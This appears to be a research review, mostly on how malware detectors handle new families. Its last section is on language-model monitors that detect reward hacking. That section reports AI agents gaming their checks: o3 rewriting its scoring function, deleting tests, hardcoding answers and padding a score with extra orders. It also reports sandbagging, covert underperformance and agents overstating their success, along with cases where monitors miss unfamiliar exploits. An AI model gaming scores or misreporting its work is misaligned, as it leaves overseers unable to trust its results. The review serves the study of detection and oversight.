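Jindal and colleagues found no loss on the one family they tested. Their detector, Neurlux, is a neural network that reads the report from a virtual machine as a text document. They removed every sample of the family Trojan.Viz.Gen.1 from training, and Neurlux still caught all 346 of them.

The 346 out of 346 result covers only one family, so it is weak evidence about how the detector would do on others. At 95% confidence, a detector that passes on one randomly chosen family could still fail on up to 95% of families. The researchers gave no false-positive rate for this test.

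Another problem is that the family labels may split close relatives. The list of large families in the same data has separate entries for Win32.Virtob.Gen.12 and Win32.Virtob.Gen.12.Dam, and for FakeAlert.88 and FakeAlert.93. Removing Trojan.Viz.Gen.1 from the training data could therefore have left some of its relatives there under other names.

Neurlux lost about ten points of accuracy when the data source or report format changed, but none when a family was missing from training. Its accuracy was 96.8% in cross-validation, 87.0% on a dataset from a different source, and 86.7% on reports from a different virtual machine system. Testing it only on missing families would have greatly overstated how well it handles new data.

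### The start of an outbreak

Analysts usually get hold of a few samples soon after a new family starts to spread. Rullo (2026), in *Phantomware*, simulated this situation with MalConv, the neural network that reads a file's raw bytes, and 57 families of Windows malware. For each target family, the procedure was:

1. Put the family's ten newest samples in the test set.
2. Put the five samples just before those in the training set, and discard all older ones.
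3. Add the training samples of the other 56 families, for an average of about 44,500 malicious files in total.
4. Train MalConv and count how many of the ten newest samples it catches.

MalConv caught 510 of 570 samples (89.5%), with a false-positive rate below 1%. It caught all ten samples from 34 of the 57 families and missed between one and nine from each of the other 23. Of the families Rullo discusses, it did worst on Vflooder, catching one of ten samples.

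The average of 89.5% describes these results poorly because detection varies so much between families. A company using such a detector would probably be fine if attacked with one of the 34 families but would have almost no protection against Vflooder, and it couldn't tell in advance which kind of family it would face.

Each family also had only ten samples. If MalConv's true recall on a family were 74%, it would catch all ten about 5% of the time, since 0.74^10 ≈ 0.05. A few of the 34 families may therefore be harder to detect than they look. The harmless files also came from a different collection than the malware, which could make the task too easy.

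MalConv's recall was much lower, at about 45%, on the Hard splits of Patel and colleagues. There the target families were absent from the training data, which had only ten families, and the researchers had picked the families for being hard. Any of these differences could explain the gap, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much the five samples helped.

### EMBER2024's three test sets

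In EMBER2024, which has far more files than any of these experiments, Joyce and colleagues trained a classifier based on decision trees on 52 weeks of files and tested it on the next 12 weeks. They then ran two more tests, replacing the ordinary malware in that test set with malware from new families in one and with malware that antivirus products missed in the other. All three tests used the same 303,000 harmless files.

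| Malware in the test | Malicious files | Harmless files per malicious file | PR AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary test set | 303,000 | 1 | 0.9971 |
| 75 new families | 2,709 | 112 | 0.8992 |
| Challenge set (missed by every antivirus product at first) | 6,315 | 48 | 0.5722 |

Part of the drop in PR AUC from 0.9971 to 0.8992 comes from malware being 112 times rarer relative to harmless files in the second row than in the first. That rarity would have lowered PR AUC even if the new families were no harder to detect.

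To see how large this effect is, take a detector with recall R and false-positive rate F, and let k be the number of harmless files per malicious file. Then:

precision = R / (R + kF)

On the ordinary test set, the classifier had 94.48% recall at a 1% false-positive rate. Suppose both figures stayed the same on the other two sets.

| Harmless files per malicious file | Precision at 94.48% recall and 1% false positives |
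| --- | --- |
| 1 | 99% |
| 48 | 66% |
| 112 | 46% |

Precision falls from 99% to 46% with no change in the detector or in how difficult the malware is.

The same figures limit PR AUC to about 0.97, even if precision is perfect up to a recall of 94.48%. Any higher recall requires a false-positive rate of at least 1%, and with 112 harmless files per malicious one, precision is then at most 47%. The change in ratio would therefore have lowered PR AUC for ordinary malware by nearly 0.03, and probably by a good deal more.

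A made-up example shows how much more is possible. Suppose that recall on ordinary malware is 20% at a false-positive rate of 0.001%, 50% at 0.01%, 80% at 0.1%, 94.48% at 1% and 99.5% at 10%. Only the 94.48% is a real measurement, but the other values are plausible for a good detector. If recall rises smoothly between these points, PR AUC is roughly:

- 0.996 with one harmless file per malicious file
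- 0.93 with 48
- 0.89 with 112

The first and last of these are very close to the real scores on the ordinary test set and the new families, so the ratio alone could explain the fall from 0.9971 to 0.8992. Joyce and colleagues conclude that performance clearly degrades on new families. They may well be right, given the results for other detectors, but this comparison is not good evidence for that conclusion.

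A researcher could make the comparison fair by drawing 2,709 files at random from the known families in the test set, combining them with the same 303,000 harmless files, and recalculating PR AUC. Any difference from 0.8992 beyond sampling error would then come from the malware. Recall on the new families at a 1% false-positive rate would be even simpler to interpret, because it doesn't depend on the ratio of malware to harmless files.

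The ratio of harmless to malicious files can't explain the challenge set's low score. With 48 harmless files per malicious one, the made-up detector scores 0.93, but the real one scored 0.5722. The challenge set also scored far below the new families, although it had fewer harmless files per malicious one. AUROC, which doesn't depend on the ratio, fell from 0.997 on the ordinary test set to 0.954 on the challenge set. This means the chance that a random malicious file gets a lower score than a random harmless one rose from about 0.3% to 4.6%.

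This suggests that files selected because antivirus products missed them are harder to detect than files that are merely from a new family. Detectors even had an advantage on the challenge files, because Joyce and colleagues collected them over all 64 weeks. Many of the files therefore date from the same period as the training data and may belong to families in it. But about 70 antivirus products had all failed to flag them, so hardly any were easy to recognise. New families haven't been selected this way, and their creators may have made no special effort to hide them or may have reused well-known tricks.

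Results on the challenge set also varied by file format, and Android apps were the strangest case. On the Android part of the challenge set, a classifier trained on all formats had a PR AUC of 0.7644, while one trained only on Android apps had 0.2374. The two scores are comparable because the test files and the ratio are the same. On ordinary Android malware, the Android-only classifier did better, with 0.9877 against 0.9737. The challenge set had only 256 Android files, and for most other formats the single-format classifier did better on both tests, so this result doesn't justify training on all formats. But it shows that the better detector on ordinary malware can be much worse on malware that others have missed.

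### The gaps side by side

The table groups results by measure because losing ten points of recall isn't equivalent to losing 0.10 in PR AUC. It omits Drebin because Arp and colleagues describe the average gain from ten samples, not the loss on a new family.

| Measure | Test | Ordinary or known malware | New or missed malware | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | Schultz and colleagues: signatures on new files, random split | 100% | 33.75% | 66 points |
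| Recall | Rhode and colleagues: adware left out, 5 seconds | 90% | 59.59% | About 30 points |
| Recall | Rhode and colleagues: trojans left out, 5 seconds | 90% | 73.86% | About 16 points |
| Recall | Rhode and colleagues: ransomware left out, 5 seconds | 98.29% | 86.77% | 11.5 points |
| Recall | Jindal and colleagues: one family left out | 96.6% | 100% | No loss |
| Recall | Rullo: five samples of each target family | No matching figure | 89.5% | Unknown |
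| Accuracy | Jindal and colleagues: different dataset | 96.8% | 87.0% | 9.8 points |
| AUROC | Joyce and colleagues: challenge set | 0.997 | 0.954 | 0.043 |
| PR AUC | Joyce and colleagues: 75 new families | 0.9971 (ratio 1:1) | 0.8992 (ratio 1:112) | Not comparable |
| PR AUC | Joyce and colleagues: challenge set | 0.9971 (ratio 1:1) | 0.5722 (ratio 1:48) | Not comparable |

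## Why do malware detectors miss some new families, and what has narrowed the gap?

How well a detector catches new families depends largely on whether its features describe malware in general or just one family, as Drebin's weights for GoldDream suggested. *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification* (Dambra, Han and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence for this, by comparing static and dynamic features on the same files.

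### Results on 1,500 unseen families

Dambra and colleagues collected 100 malicious Windows programs from each of 670 families, along with 16,611 harmless programs. They drew 24 or 25 malicious programs from each family so that the total matched the number of harmless ones, then trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. One model used static features, another used dynamic features recorded while each program ran for up to five minutes, and a third used both.

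They then tested the models on 18,000 malicious files from 1,500 families that were absent from training. This test set has no harmless files, so the accuracy they report on it is recall and should be compared with recall on the known families.

| Features | Recall on known families | Recall on unseen families | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Static | 95.7% | 81.5% | −14.2 points |
| Dynamic | 89.2% | 89.8% | +0.6 points |
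| Both | 93.4% | 90.8% | −2.6 points |

The dynamic model did not get worse. Its accuracy in the ordinary test was 92.9%, so comparing accuracies would wrongly suggest a three-point loss. Dambra and colleagues describe the model as getting worse, perhaps because of this comparison. The static model's miss rate, however, rose from 4.3% to 18.5%.

All three models had false-positive rates of about 4%, judging by their precision and recall in the ordinary test, where half the files were malicious. Antivirus software needs a far lower rate, and the stricter threshold required to reach it could greatly reduce recall on new families.

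The unseen families were also easier to detect than those in a real outbreak would be. At least 20 antivirus products flagged each file in the test set, so no file was hard for every product. The files came from the same VirusTotal feed and the same months as the training malware. This makes the test good for separating the effect of a new family from the effect of time, but poor for predicting how a detector would do on the next year's malware.

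The order reversed on a different test set, which seems to consist of 16,500 malicious files that labelling software could not assign to any family. Dambra and colleagues call these files singletons. The static model caught 94.3% of them, the dynamic model 80.5%, and the combined model 98.5%. Some of these files may belong to known families whose names the antivirus products failed to agree on, so this set is a weaker test of how well the models detect new families. Still, dynamic features are clearly not always better on files outside the training set. Only the combined model did well on both test sets.

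### Training on few examples per family

Dambra and colleagues also trained on an uneven set, in which 29% of the families had one file and another 41% had between two and five. Recall on known families hardly changed, but recall on unseen families fell sharply for two of the three models.

| Features | Known families, uneven training | Unseen families, even training | Unseen families, uneven training |
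| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Static | 96.0% | 81.5% | 65.3% |
| Dynamic | 88.6% | 89.8% | 85.5% |
| Both | 92.7% | 90.8% | 63.7% |

The ordinary test gave no warning of this. On the singletons the damage was even worse for the dynamic model, which caught only 32.8%.

Dambra and colleagues blame the many families with too few files to learn from. That is plausible, but the uneven training set also differed in other ways. It had 4,821 malicious files instead of 16,611, and more than three harmless files for each malicious one instead of equal numbers. A classifier trained mostly on harmless files tends to flag fewer files, which would reduce detection most among borderline files, and those probably include many from new families. The researchers could have isolated the effect of unevenness by also training on 4,821 malicious files spread evenly, about seven per family, with the same harmless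 files.

Another of their experiments supports the idea that variety matters. As they added families to the training data, recall on unseen families rose for both static and dynamic features. The dynamic model did worse than the static model when trained on few families, but overtook it once there were enough.

### Features that identify a family

Static features can fail on a new family even when they work almost perfectly on known ones. Suppose all 25 training files from one family contain the same six-byte sequence, left by a routine its author wrote, and no harmless file contains it. The sequence perfectly separates these files from harmless ones, so the training algorithm gives it a lot of weight. The algorithm does the same with other sequences for other families, and the model in effect learns a large set of signatures. If a new family contains none of them, the model has little evidence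 against it and classifies it as harmless.

The feature importances that Dambra and colleagues report fit this account. A feature's importance measures how much it helps the trees sort the training files. Short byte sequences made up 51% of the static model's total importance, and sequences of processor instructions made up another 21%.

The researchers also trained models to name a file's family, so we can compare the features that indicate malware with those that indicate a particular family. Operations on the Windows registry, a database of system settings, accounted for 17% of feature importance when the combined model was detecting malware, but only 0.5% when it was naming families. Many families edit the same registry keys, for example to start automatically with Windows or to disable its security features, while harmless programs have no need to. A new family with the same goals will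 probably edit them too. Byte sequences accounted for about 40% of feature importance in both tasks.

Some dynamic features are less general. The dynamic model also used the names of about 60,000 files and 28,000 processes, and some of these names appeared only a few times in training. A model trained on few families can easily come to rely on such names, which may be why the dynamic model needed so many families before it did well.

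### Packers that help by accident

A detector can also catch a new family for reasons that have little to do with malicious behavior. At least 22% of the malware in the balanced collection used an off-the-shelf packer or a similar protection tool. The share of packed files in a family had almost no correlation (0.015) with how well the static model detected that family, although one might expect packing to defeat static features.

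Common packers leave some parts of a file unchanged, and some encrypt the rest so weakly that distinctive byte sequences can still be recognised. Byte sequences accounted for 62% of feature importance on packed files and 49% on the others. A detector could therefore recognise a new family because it uses the same packer as malware in the training data. Dambra and colleagues did not test this on the unseen families. If it does happen, malware authors can remove the benefit by switching packers, and harmless programs that use the same packer may set off false alarms.

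### Families that are hard even when known

Some families, like Gappusin, are hard to detect whether or not they are new. Of the ten known families on which the static model had the lowest recall, six were grayware, which is unwanted software that isn't clearly malicious, and four were viruses in the strict sense, programs that insert themselves into other files. An infected file consists largely of the original program's harmless code. The static model caught only 40% of the files from one such virus, Pioneer, despite training on it.

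Grayware is hard to classify because the categories themselves are blurred. *Transcending TRANSCEND* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an app that asks for access to the phone's contacts, which is suspicious in a torch app but normal in a messaging app. A detector whose only input is the request cannot tell the two apart, however many examples it has.

Dynamic features have a different weakness, because malware often does nothing revealing while it is being observed. Dambra and colleagues cite measurements showing that 40–80% of modern malware uses at least one technique to evade analysis. Other programs need a server that no longer exists. The dynamic model detected every file in 69% of the known families, against 36% for the static model, but it detected no files in its ten worst families. In each of those ten, at least 65% of the files had missing behavioural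 data. Missing data doesn't fully explain the failures, though, because its correlation with recall across all families was weak and not statistically significant.

### Spurious cues

A detector may also have learned to recognise where files came from, like the Android classifier that relied on play.google.com. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* explains how this bias arises. In AndroZoo, a large collection of apps, about 80% of apps come from Google Play, but an app flagged by at least ten antivirus products has a 70% chance of coming from a Chinese app market. A researcher who samples without checking the source will get mostly Google Play apps in the harmless class and mostly Chinese-market apps in the malicious class.

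The researchers built two datasets with the same 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play. One added 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese markets, and the other added 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play. When all the apps came from Google Play, so that detectors could not identify malware by its source, Drebin's recall fell from 96.4% to 84.6%, and that of another detector, Opseqs, fell from 88.3% to 73.4%. Drebin's accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because most of the apps were harmless.

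An experiment in the same paper, on identifying programmers by their coding style, suggests why models pick up such cues. The data came from a programming competition in which many entrants paste a personal template, including code they never use, into every solution. When the researchers removed the unused code from the test files, the accuracy of two leading methods fell by 48%. When they also removed it from the training files and retrained the methods, accuracy was only 6–7% below the original. The methods could have learned real differences in style, but they relied on the template because it was an easier cue.

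Dambra and colleagues' study could have a similar problem. Their harmless files came from programs freshly installed from Chocolatey, a software repository, while both the known and the unseen malware came from VirusTotal. A model that partly learned to tell the two sources apart would keep its high recall on unseen families. A test on harmless files from a third source would show whether this happened.

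### Authors who react to detection

Malware also changes because its authors want it to escape detection. *FARM* (2026) divides this drift into new families and changes to known ones. Those changes can go well beyond disguising the code. Rullo describes how a ransomware family might stop encrypting files directly and instead inject code into another program that does the encrypting. The ransomware would then behave quite differently while doing the victim the same harm.

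Harmless software changes too, but this seems to hurt detectors less. Barbero and colleagues followed Android apps for four years after training a detector. The share of harmless apps that looked unfamiliar stayed fairly stable, while the share of malware that did changed along with the detector's performance. They conclude that changes in malware caused most of the decline in performance.

Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026), in *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, propose a way to measure how far individual features have drifted. For each feature, they test whether it is significantly associated with malware or with harmless files, first in the training data and then in newer data. A feature scores as follows:

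- +1 if it points the same way in both periods
- −1 if it reverses direction, or is significant in only one period
- 0 if it is significant in neither

The stability score β is the average over all features. If 60 features out of 100 keep their direction, 10 reverse, 20 lose their association and 10 never had one, then β = (60 − 30) / 100 = 0.3. Minnei and colleagues found that the score correlates with detector performance. Calculating it requires labels for the new files, so it is more useful for explaining a decline than for predicting one.

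### Rejecting unfamiliar files

One remedy is to let the detector decline to judge. Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues (2017), in *Transcend*, proposed a method for this, which Barbero and colleagues later refined and tested on more realistic data. It works in four steps:

1. Choose a measure of how strange a file is for its class. For a linear classifier such as Drebin, this can be how close the file lies to the boundary between malicious and harmless.
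2. Calculate the measure for files with known labels, which serve as a reference set.
3. When a new file arrives, let the classifier predict its class, then find the share of reference files in that class that are at least as strange. This share is the file's p-value.
4. If the p-value is below a threshold for that class, reject the prediction and set the file aside.

Suppose the classifier calls an app harmless, but only 3 of 200 harmless reference apps are at least as strange as this one. The p-value is 0.015, which is below a threshold of 0.05, so the app goes to an analyst.

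Barbero and colleagues trained Drebin on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from the next 48 months. When Drebin classified every app, the area under its monthly F1 scores (AUT) was 0.48. One version of their rejection method raised AUT to 0.83 on the apps it kept, and another, which takes a majority vote of ten classifiers, raised it to 0.95. Rejecting apps based on the classifier's own probabilities raised AUT only from 0.46 to 0.53.

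These scores leave out the rejected apps, which somebody still has to examine. The researchers set the thresholds to reject up to 15% of apps, and the rate rose a little each year, to an average of 26 apps a day. They cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 samples a day, so this workload seems manageable, but a security company receives far more files than their dataset contains. In the version that reached 0.83, all the malicious apps that the method rejected were ones Drebin would have missed.

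The original *Transcend* results were probably too good. *Transcend* simulated drift by training on one collection of apps and testing on another. Barbero and colleagues found that the training and test malware differed far more in that setup than in their own data, where the malware changed naturally, and large differences are easier to spot.

The method can also miss a new family when it measures strangeness by closeness to the classifier's boundary. A new family that resembles ordinary harmless apps can lie far from the boundary on the harmless side. The classifier then labels it harmless and the p-value looks normal, so nobody examines it.

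### Recognising that a family is new

Analysts would benefit from knowing which malicious files come from new families, but identifying these files has proved difficult. In *MOTIF*, Joyce, Amlani and colleagues (2021) tried to do so with Windows malware whose families they had taken from expert reports. They held out 131 files, each the only member of its family, and 297 files from other families. They trained three standard outlier detectors on the remaining files and tested whether the detectors could pick out the 131.

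| Outlier detector | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Isolation Forest | 0 | 0 |
| Local Outlier Factor | 0.265 | 0.206 |
| One-class SVM | 0.233 | 0.382 |

New families made up 31% of the test files, so flagging files at random would give a precision of about 0.31. All three detectors had lower precision than that. The one-class SVM draws a boundary around the training data and flags whatever falls outside. Its figures imply that it flagged a larger share of the files from known families (about 165 of 297, or 56%) than of the files from new families (about 50 of 131, or 38%).

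The test was hard because most families in the dataset have five files or fewer, so there were few examples of even the known families. Some of the new families were also variants of known ones or shared a packer with them.

*DeepOrigin* (Cordonsky, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2018) reports a much better result, with 97.7% accuracy at telling known families from new ones. The researchers, who worked for the security company Deep Instinct, trained a neural network to name 14 families and then used the 30 numbers in its second-to-last layer. They expected these numbers to be low for files from a new family, since the network had learned to respond strongly only to the 14. But their task was easier, because they had only 14 known families and thousands of files to learn them from, and the new files were all ransomware. Accuracy is also a generous measure here. If the test combined their 2,163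 later files from known families with all 160 new ones, labelling every file as known would score 93%.

Dambra and colleagues found that their model for naming families became noticeably less certain on files from unseen families, but they did not test whether this uncertainty could reliably identify those files. More recent systems use novelty as only one piece of evidence. *EGAMA-RC* (2026), which analyses the contents of a computer's memory, uses a novelty score to decide which files need a closer look. It was partly a response to an earlier study in which spyware families remained hard to detect when left out of training.

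A detector can flag a new family as malware without identifying it as new. The failures in *MOTIF* mean that analysts may not learn of a new family promptly, and that a rule such as "send every new family to an expert" is hard to automate.

### Retraining on selected files

Security companies can also keep retraining their detectors. Labelling takes the most effort, because experts have to examine files by hand. Researchers therefore use active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the files most worth labelling. *DRMD* (2025) points out that active learning is closely related to rejection, since a method that finds predictions likely to be wrong can be used for either.

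Minnei and colleagues combine active learning with pseudo-labels, labels the detector assigns itself. For each new batch of files, experts label a small selection and the detector trains on them. The updated detector then labels the remaining files it is most confident about, and trains again on all the labelled files. Training on the expert labels first helps because a detector that has already adapted to the new batch makes fewer mistakes when it labels the rest. On both Windows and Android malware, this method cut expert labels by up to 90% and performed comparably to having experts label every file.

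Pseudo-labels don't work indefinitely on their own. Barbero and colleagues tested DroidEvolver, an Android detector that updates itself using its own predictions. Its performance held steady for most of a two-year test, then deteriorated in the last four months as it trained on its own mistakes. *ADAPT* (2025) presents a newer pseudo-labelling method that delays the effects of drift, but says expert labels may eventually become necessary.

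New families are a particular problem for this kind of retraining. Suppose a detector gives a file from a new family a score of 0.02, where 0 means certainly harmless and 1 certainly malicious. Methods that send the most uncertain files to experts will skip it, because its score is far from 0.5. The detector may then label the file harmless and train on that label, which makes it more likely to miss the rest of the family. Some selection methods avoid this by choosing files that are very different from all those already labelled. CoreSet, one of the eight methods Minnei and colleagues compared, works this way.

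Retraining also comes too late for the first victims of a new family. *HYDRA* (2026) uses a common test design, in which the detector can request between 50 and 400 labels from one month's apps before it is tested on the next month's. A family that first appears in the test month has no labels until that month is over. With retraining, a detector lacks samples of a new family for weeks instead of years, and even a few samples can help a lot, as ten did for Drebin.

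Companies could save more work by retraining only when the data have changed. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) looks for changes in the files themselves rather than in performance, which would require labels to measure. Abrupt changes are easier to detect than gradual ones, and new families as small as those in EMBER2024 could easily go unnoticed. *Detecting and Explaining Malware Family Evolution Using Rule-Based Drift Analysis* (2026) reports 92% accuracy at detecting changes within six families, but the method requires each file's family label, so it cannot flag new families.

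Most of these studies report performance on all malware together, which can hide failures on new families. Researchers now have the data to report results for new families separately. The LAMDA dataset contains about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025 and covers 1,380 malware families. *CITADEL* (2025), another method that combines active learning with pseudo-labels, uses this dataset.

### Adding synthetic malware

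When only a few samples exist, researchers can generate artificial ones. Rullo's method, Phantomware, does this for MalConv, which had caught 510 of 570 files with five training samples from each target family. MalConv converts each file into 128 numbers before classifying it, and Phantomware creates new sets of 128 numbers without producing working malware.

It starts from harmless files of two kinds, those most similar to the target family and those at the edges of the harmless class. It then works out the direction Δ that leads from these harmless files towards the target family, with more weight on the numbers that best separate the two. Each synthetic sample is:

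synthetic sample = g + αΔ

Here g is a harmless file's set of numbers, and α is a random value between 0.1 and 1. Rullo generated 50 such samples per family, labelled them malicious, and retrained only the last layer of MalConv. This was meant to train the detector to flag files whose numbers are close to a harmless file's but shifted towards the new family's.

Rullo applied Phantomware to the 23 families from which MalConv had missed at least one file. Recall on these families rose from 74% to 95%, bringing the total detected to 558 of 570. Using 500 synthetic samples instead of 50 made little difference. Rullo also tried the more usual approach of altering real malware until it evades the detector and then training on the results. With 11 attack techniques, this did about as well except on five families, but took around 11 hours per family, compared with about six minutes for Phantomware.

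Retraining brought this improvement but also raised MalConv's false-positive rate from below 1% to between 1% and 8%, depending on the family. On 10,000 harmless files, that means 100 to 800 false alarms instead of fewer than 100.

Any detector catches more malware if it flags more files, so the rise in recall does not show that training on the synthetic samples made MalConv better at telling the new families from benign files. Rullo could have checked by lowering the original MalConv's threshold until its false-positive rate matched the retrained version's. If the original then caught nearly as many of the 570 files, a company could get about the same benefit by lowering the threshold instead of retraining.

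## How well do monitors that read transcripts detect reward hacks from new sources?

Even fairly cheap language models detect most of the reward hacks in public datasets without any extra training. A small model trained on labelled hacks is almost perfect on new examples from the same datasets, but does much worse on some datasets it wasn't trained on.

"New" means different things for trained detectors and prompted judges. Researchers know what a detector was trained on, so they can leave out a source and measure how much worse the detector does on it. A judge that is only prompted to look for reward hacking hasn't been fitted to any of the sources, but its original training data may have included the same tricks or even the datasets themselves. Its results show which sources are hard, but not how much its performance drops on sources it hasn't seen.

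### Language models without extra training

Quan and colleagues gave six models the same prompt and 5,021 responses from six of the sources in RH-Detect. Each model read the task and the response, then gave a probability from 0 to 100 that the response was a hack. It did not see the name of the source or the type of hack. The table shows the five models that judged all six sources. Accuracy and false-positive rates use a threshold of 50.

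| Judge | AUROC, all sources pooled | AUROC, average over sources | False-positive rate | Accuracy on MALT and TRACE | Accuracy on the other four sources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 0.943 | 3.5% | 80.2% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 0.951 | 2.2% | 82.5% | 95.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 0.933 | 6.4% | 81.2% | 91.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 0.891 | 6.2% | 76.2% | 88.3% |
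| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 0.857 | 35.3% | 83.0% | 73.6% |

The pooled AUROC can overstate how well a judge detects hacks, because it also compares hacks from one source with clean responses from another. If one source has obvious hacks and another has obviously clean responses, telling them apart raises the judge's score. Averaging the per-source AUROCs avoids this, and Gemini scores higher than Qwen on that average.

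The four strongest of these judges were 10.7 to 15.9 points less accurate on MALT and TRACE, which contain long transcripts of agents using tools, than on the other sources. Their recall fell by 24.7 to 28.4 points, so nearly all the extra errors were missed hacks. GPT-5 Nano was more accurate on MALT and TRACE, but only because it raised fewer false alarms there. Quan and colleagues warn that these two sources differ from the others in many ways at once, including length, task, mix of hacks and how people checked the labels.

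TRACE seems to account for most of the drop. Of the six sources, only MALT has transcripts in the deception category, and they make up 407 of its 419 transcripts. Qwen 3.5 Flash classified 90.9% of these 407 correctly. Its accuracy on MALT and TRACE together was 80.2%, so it must have classified only about 72% of the remaining transcripts correctly, and nearly all of those come from TRACE. The same calculation gives about 75% for Gemini. Long records of tool use can't fully explain the drop, because MALT consists of them too. However, Quan and colleagues excluded transcripts of more than 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which removed 153 of the 572 MALT transcripts, and the judges might have done worse on those.

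TRACE is hard partly by design. For *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 write coding sessions with hacks that a reader would notice only by thinking critically, as well as clean sessions that take some effort to recognize as clean. After three software engineers reviewed the results, 268 hacking sessions and 249 clean ones remained. A judge's score on TRACE is therefore a poor guide to how well the judge would detect hacks that models produce by themselves.

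GPT-5.2, the best judge that Deshpande and colleagues tested, scored 45% when it read each session alone and 63% when it read sessions in groups. This score is the average of the F1 scores for the hacking and clean classes, although the paper calls it a detection rate, and guessing would get about 50%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a much cheaper model, seems to have done far better on the same sessions in RH-Detect. Different prompts probably explain much of the gap, so a judge's score on a dataset depends on the prompt as well as the model.

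Reading sessions in groups may help because the judge can compare a suspicious session with normal ones. GPT-5.2 did better when more of the group was clean. Developers could group sessions during training, when a model usually makes several attempts at the same task. Deshpande and colleagues also found that judges had more trouble with hacks that depend on the task's meaning than with hacks visible in the code's form, while people were good at both.

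Newer models do well as monitors on MALT, a dataset METR (2025) built because it had no reliable labels for checking its own monitors. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested monitors including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the strongest caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging, which is deliberately poor work that hides a model's abilities. Some of the hacks were easy to spot. In one, o3 rewrote the function that scored its work and explained in its reasoning that the scorer would now accept every submission. Hall and Thompson also tried Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, but both refused the task when given METR's prompt.

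### What hidden tests and judges miss

The programming problems in EvilGenie allow a closer look at individual errors. Gabor and colleagues found hidden tests unreliable in several ways:

- Some honest solutions passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one, because they were too slow or missed an unusual case.
- Three of Claude Code's solutions passed every hidden test without solving the general problem, because the tests covered too few situations. Gabor and colleagues class these as heuristic solutions, a grey area short of reward hacking.
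- Some attempts to hardcode answers failed even the visible tests, so an evaluator who examined only passing solutions would never see them.

Checking for edited test files also caused false alarms. Gemini deleted the test script in six cases, but its solution was correct each time. Gabor and colleagues think it had learned to clean up after itself.

When GPT-5 judged solutions to problems with clear rules, it missed none of the confirmed hacks and wrongly flagged one solution. On problems where the tests rejected valid answers, it missed two hacks and wrongly flagged two solutions, although most of these cases were debatable. The 308 solutions contained only 12 confirmed hacks, so the true error rates could be much higher.

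These results are even weaker evidence about unfamiliar hacks, because people mainly reviewed solutions that some automatic method had flagged and checked only a sample of the rest. A new kind of hack that every judge and test missed would probably have counted as an honest solution.

### An exploit that the prompt did not name

*Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) tested judges on an exploit that their prompts did not mention. An agent had to match four orders with delivery records. The score it saw was the share of orders on its submitted list that it had marked complete. The prompts described two ways to cheat: removing unfinished orders from the list and marking orders complete without doing the work.

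The unnamed exploit was to add orders from another batch and complete them. An agent that finishes two of the four required orders scores 50%. If it adds and completes two extra orders, it has finished four of six, and its score rises to 67% with no progress on the task.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite caught all ten scripted examples of the two named exploits. It caught none of the five examples of the third, unnamed exploit, and none of another 25 in a replication. One prompt said that only the two named actions counted, so Gemini was following instructions when it missed the third. But it also missed the third with a prompt that defined manipulation as any action that raises the score without real progress.

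In the replication, 82 of Gemini's 100 explanations mentioned the agent's extra orders, but treated them as harmless additional work and did not connect them to the higher score. Developers can't fix this kind of failure by giving the judge a more complete transcript, because the transcript already showed the extra orders.

A much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged all 25 examples when given the full record of actions, and none of 25 honest failures that looked similar. But every explanation falsely claimed that the agent had removed required orders from the list, apparently because the model mistook an addition for a removal. This resembles a malware detector that catches a new family because it recognizes the packer, and there is no reason to expect the same luck with the next exploit.

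A program with two rules caught every known exploit in the study but none of the examples of the new one, as a malware signature would.

Kezendirane's test covers only one new exploit, in one artificial task, with all examples generated by the same script. The 25 repetitions show that Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reliably misses this exploit, but they don't show what share of other exploits it would miss. People might also disagree about whether completing extra orders is cheating. The test is still a useful warning, because Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was among the best judges in RH-Detect.

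Monitors can also miss bad behaviour that doesn't look like cheating. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported that its monitors mostly missed cases where GPT-6 Astra did worse work on safety research without saying so.

### False alarms

A judge that catches nearly every hack may still be impractical if people have to check everything it flags. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. That is a plausible rate for reward hacking in ordinary use, though misrepresenting success isn't the same as reward hacking.

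If 2% of sessions are bad and a judge catches all of them, only 29% of its flags will be correct at a false-positive rate of 5%, and 48% at the 2.2% rate Gemini had in RH-Detect. Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not yet suitable where people need to catch almost every case.

Honest failures are particularly hard for monitors to distinguish from successful hacks, because an agent's mistake can also leave it with a score higher than its real progress. Kezendirane tested monitors on 14 exploit attempts and 35 honest failures.

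| Monitor | Exploit attempts caught | Honest failures wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt listing the two exploits | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt defining manipulation by its effect | 4 of 14 | 0 of 35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, prompt defining manipulation by its effect | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 |
| Two fixed rules | 14 of 14 | 1 of 35 |

Changing the prompt mostly made Llama stricter or more lenient. Gemini was better at telling hacks from mistakes, although 14 exploit attempts are too few for a precise comparison.

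False-positive rates can also change when the honest failures are of a new kind. With the full record of actions and the prompt that defines manipulation by its effect, Gemini flagged three of the 35 honest failures in this test (9%) and seven of the 25 in the later replication (28%).

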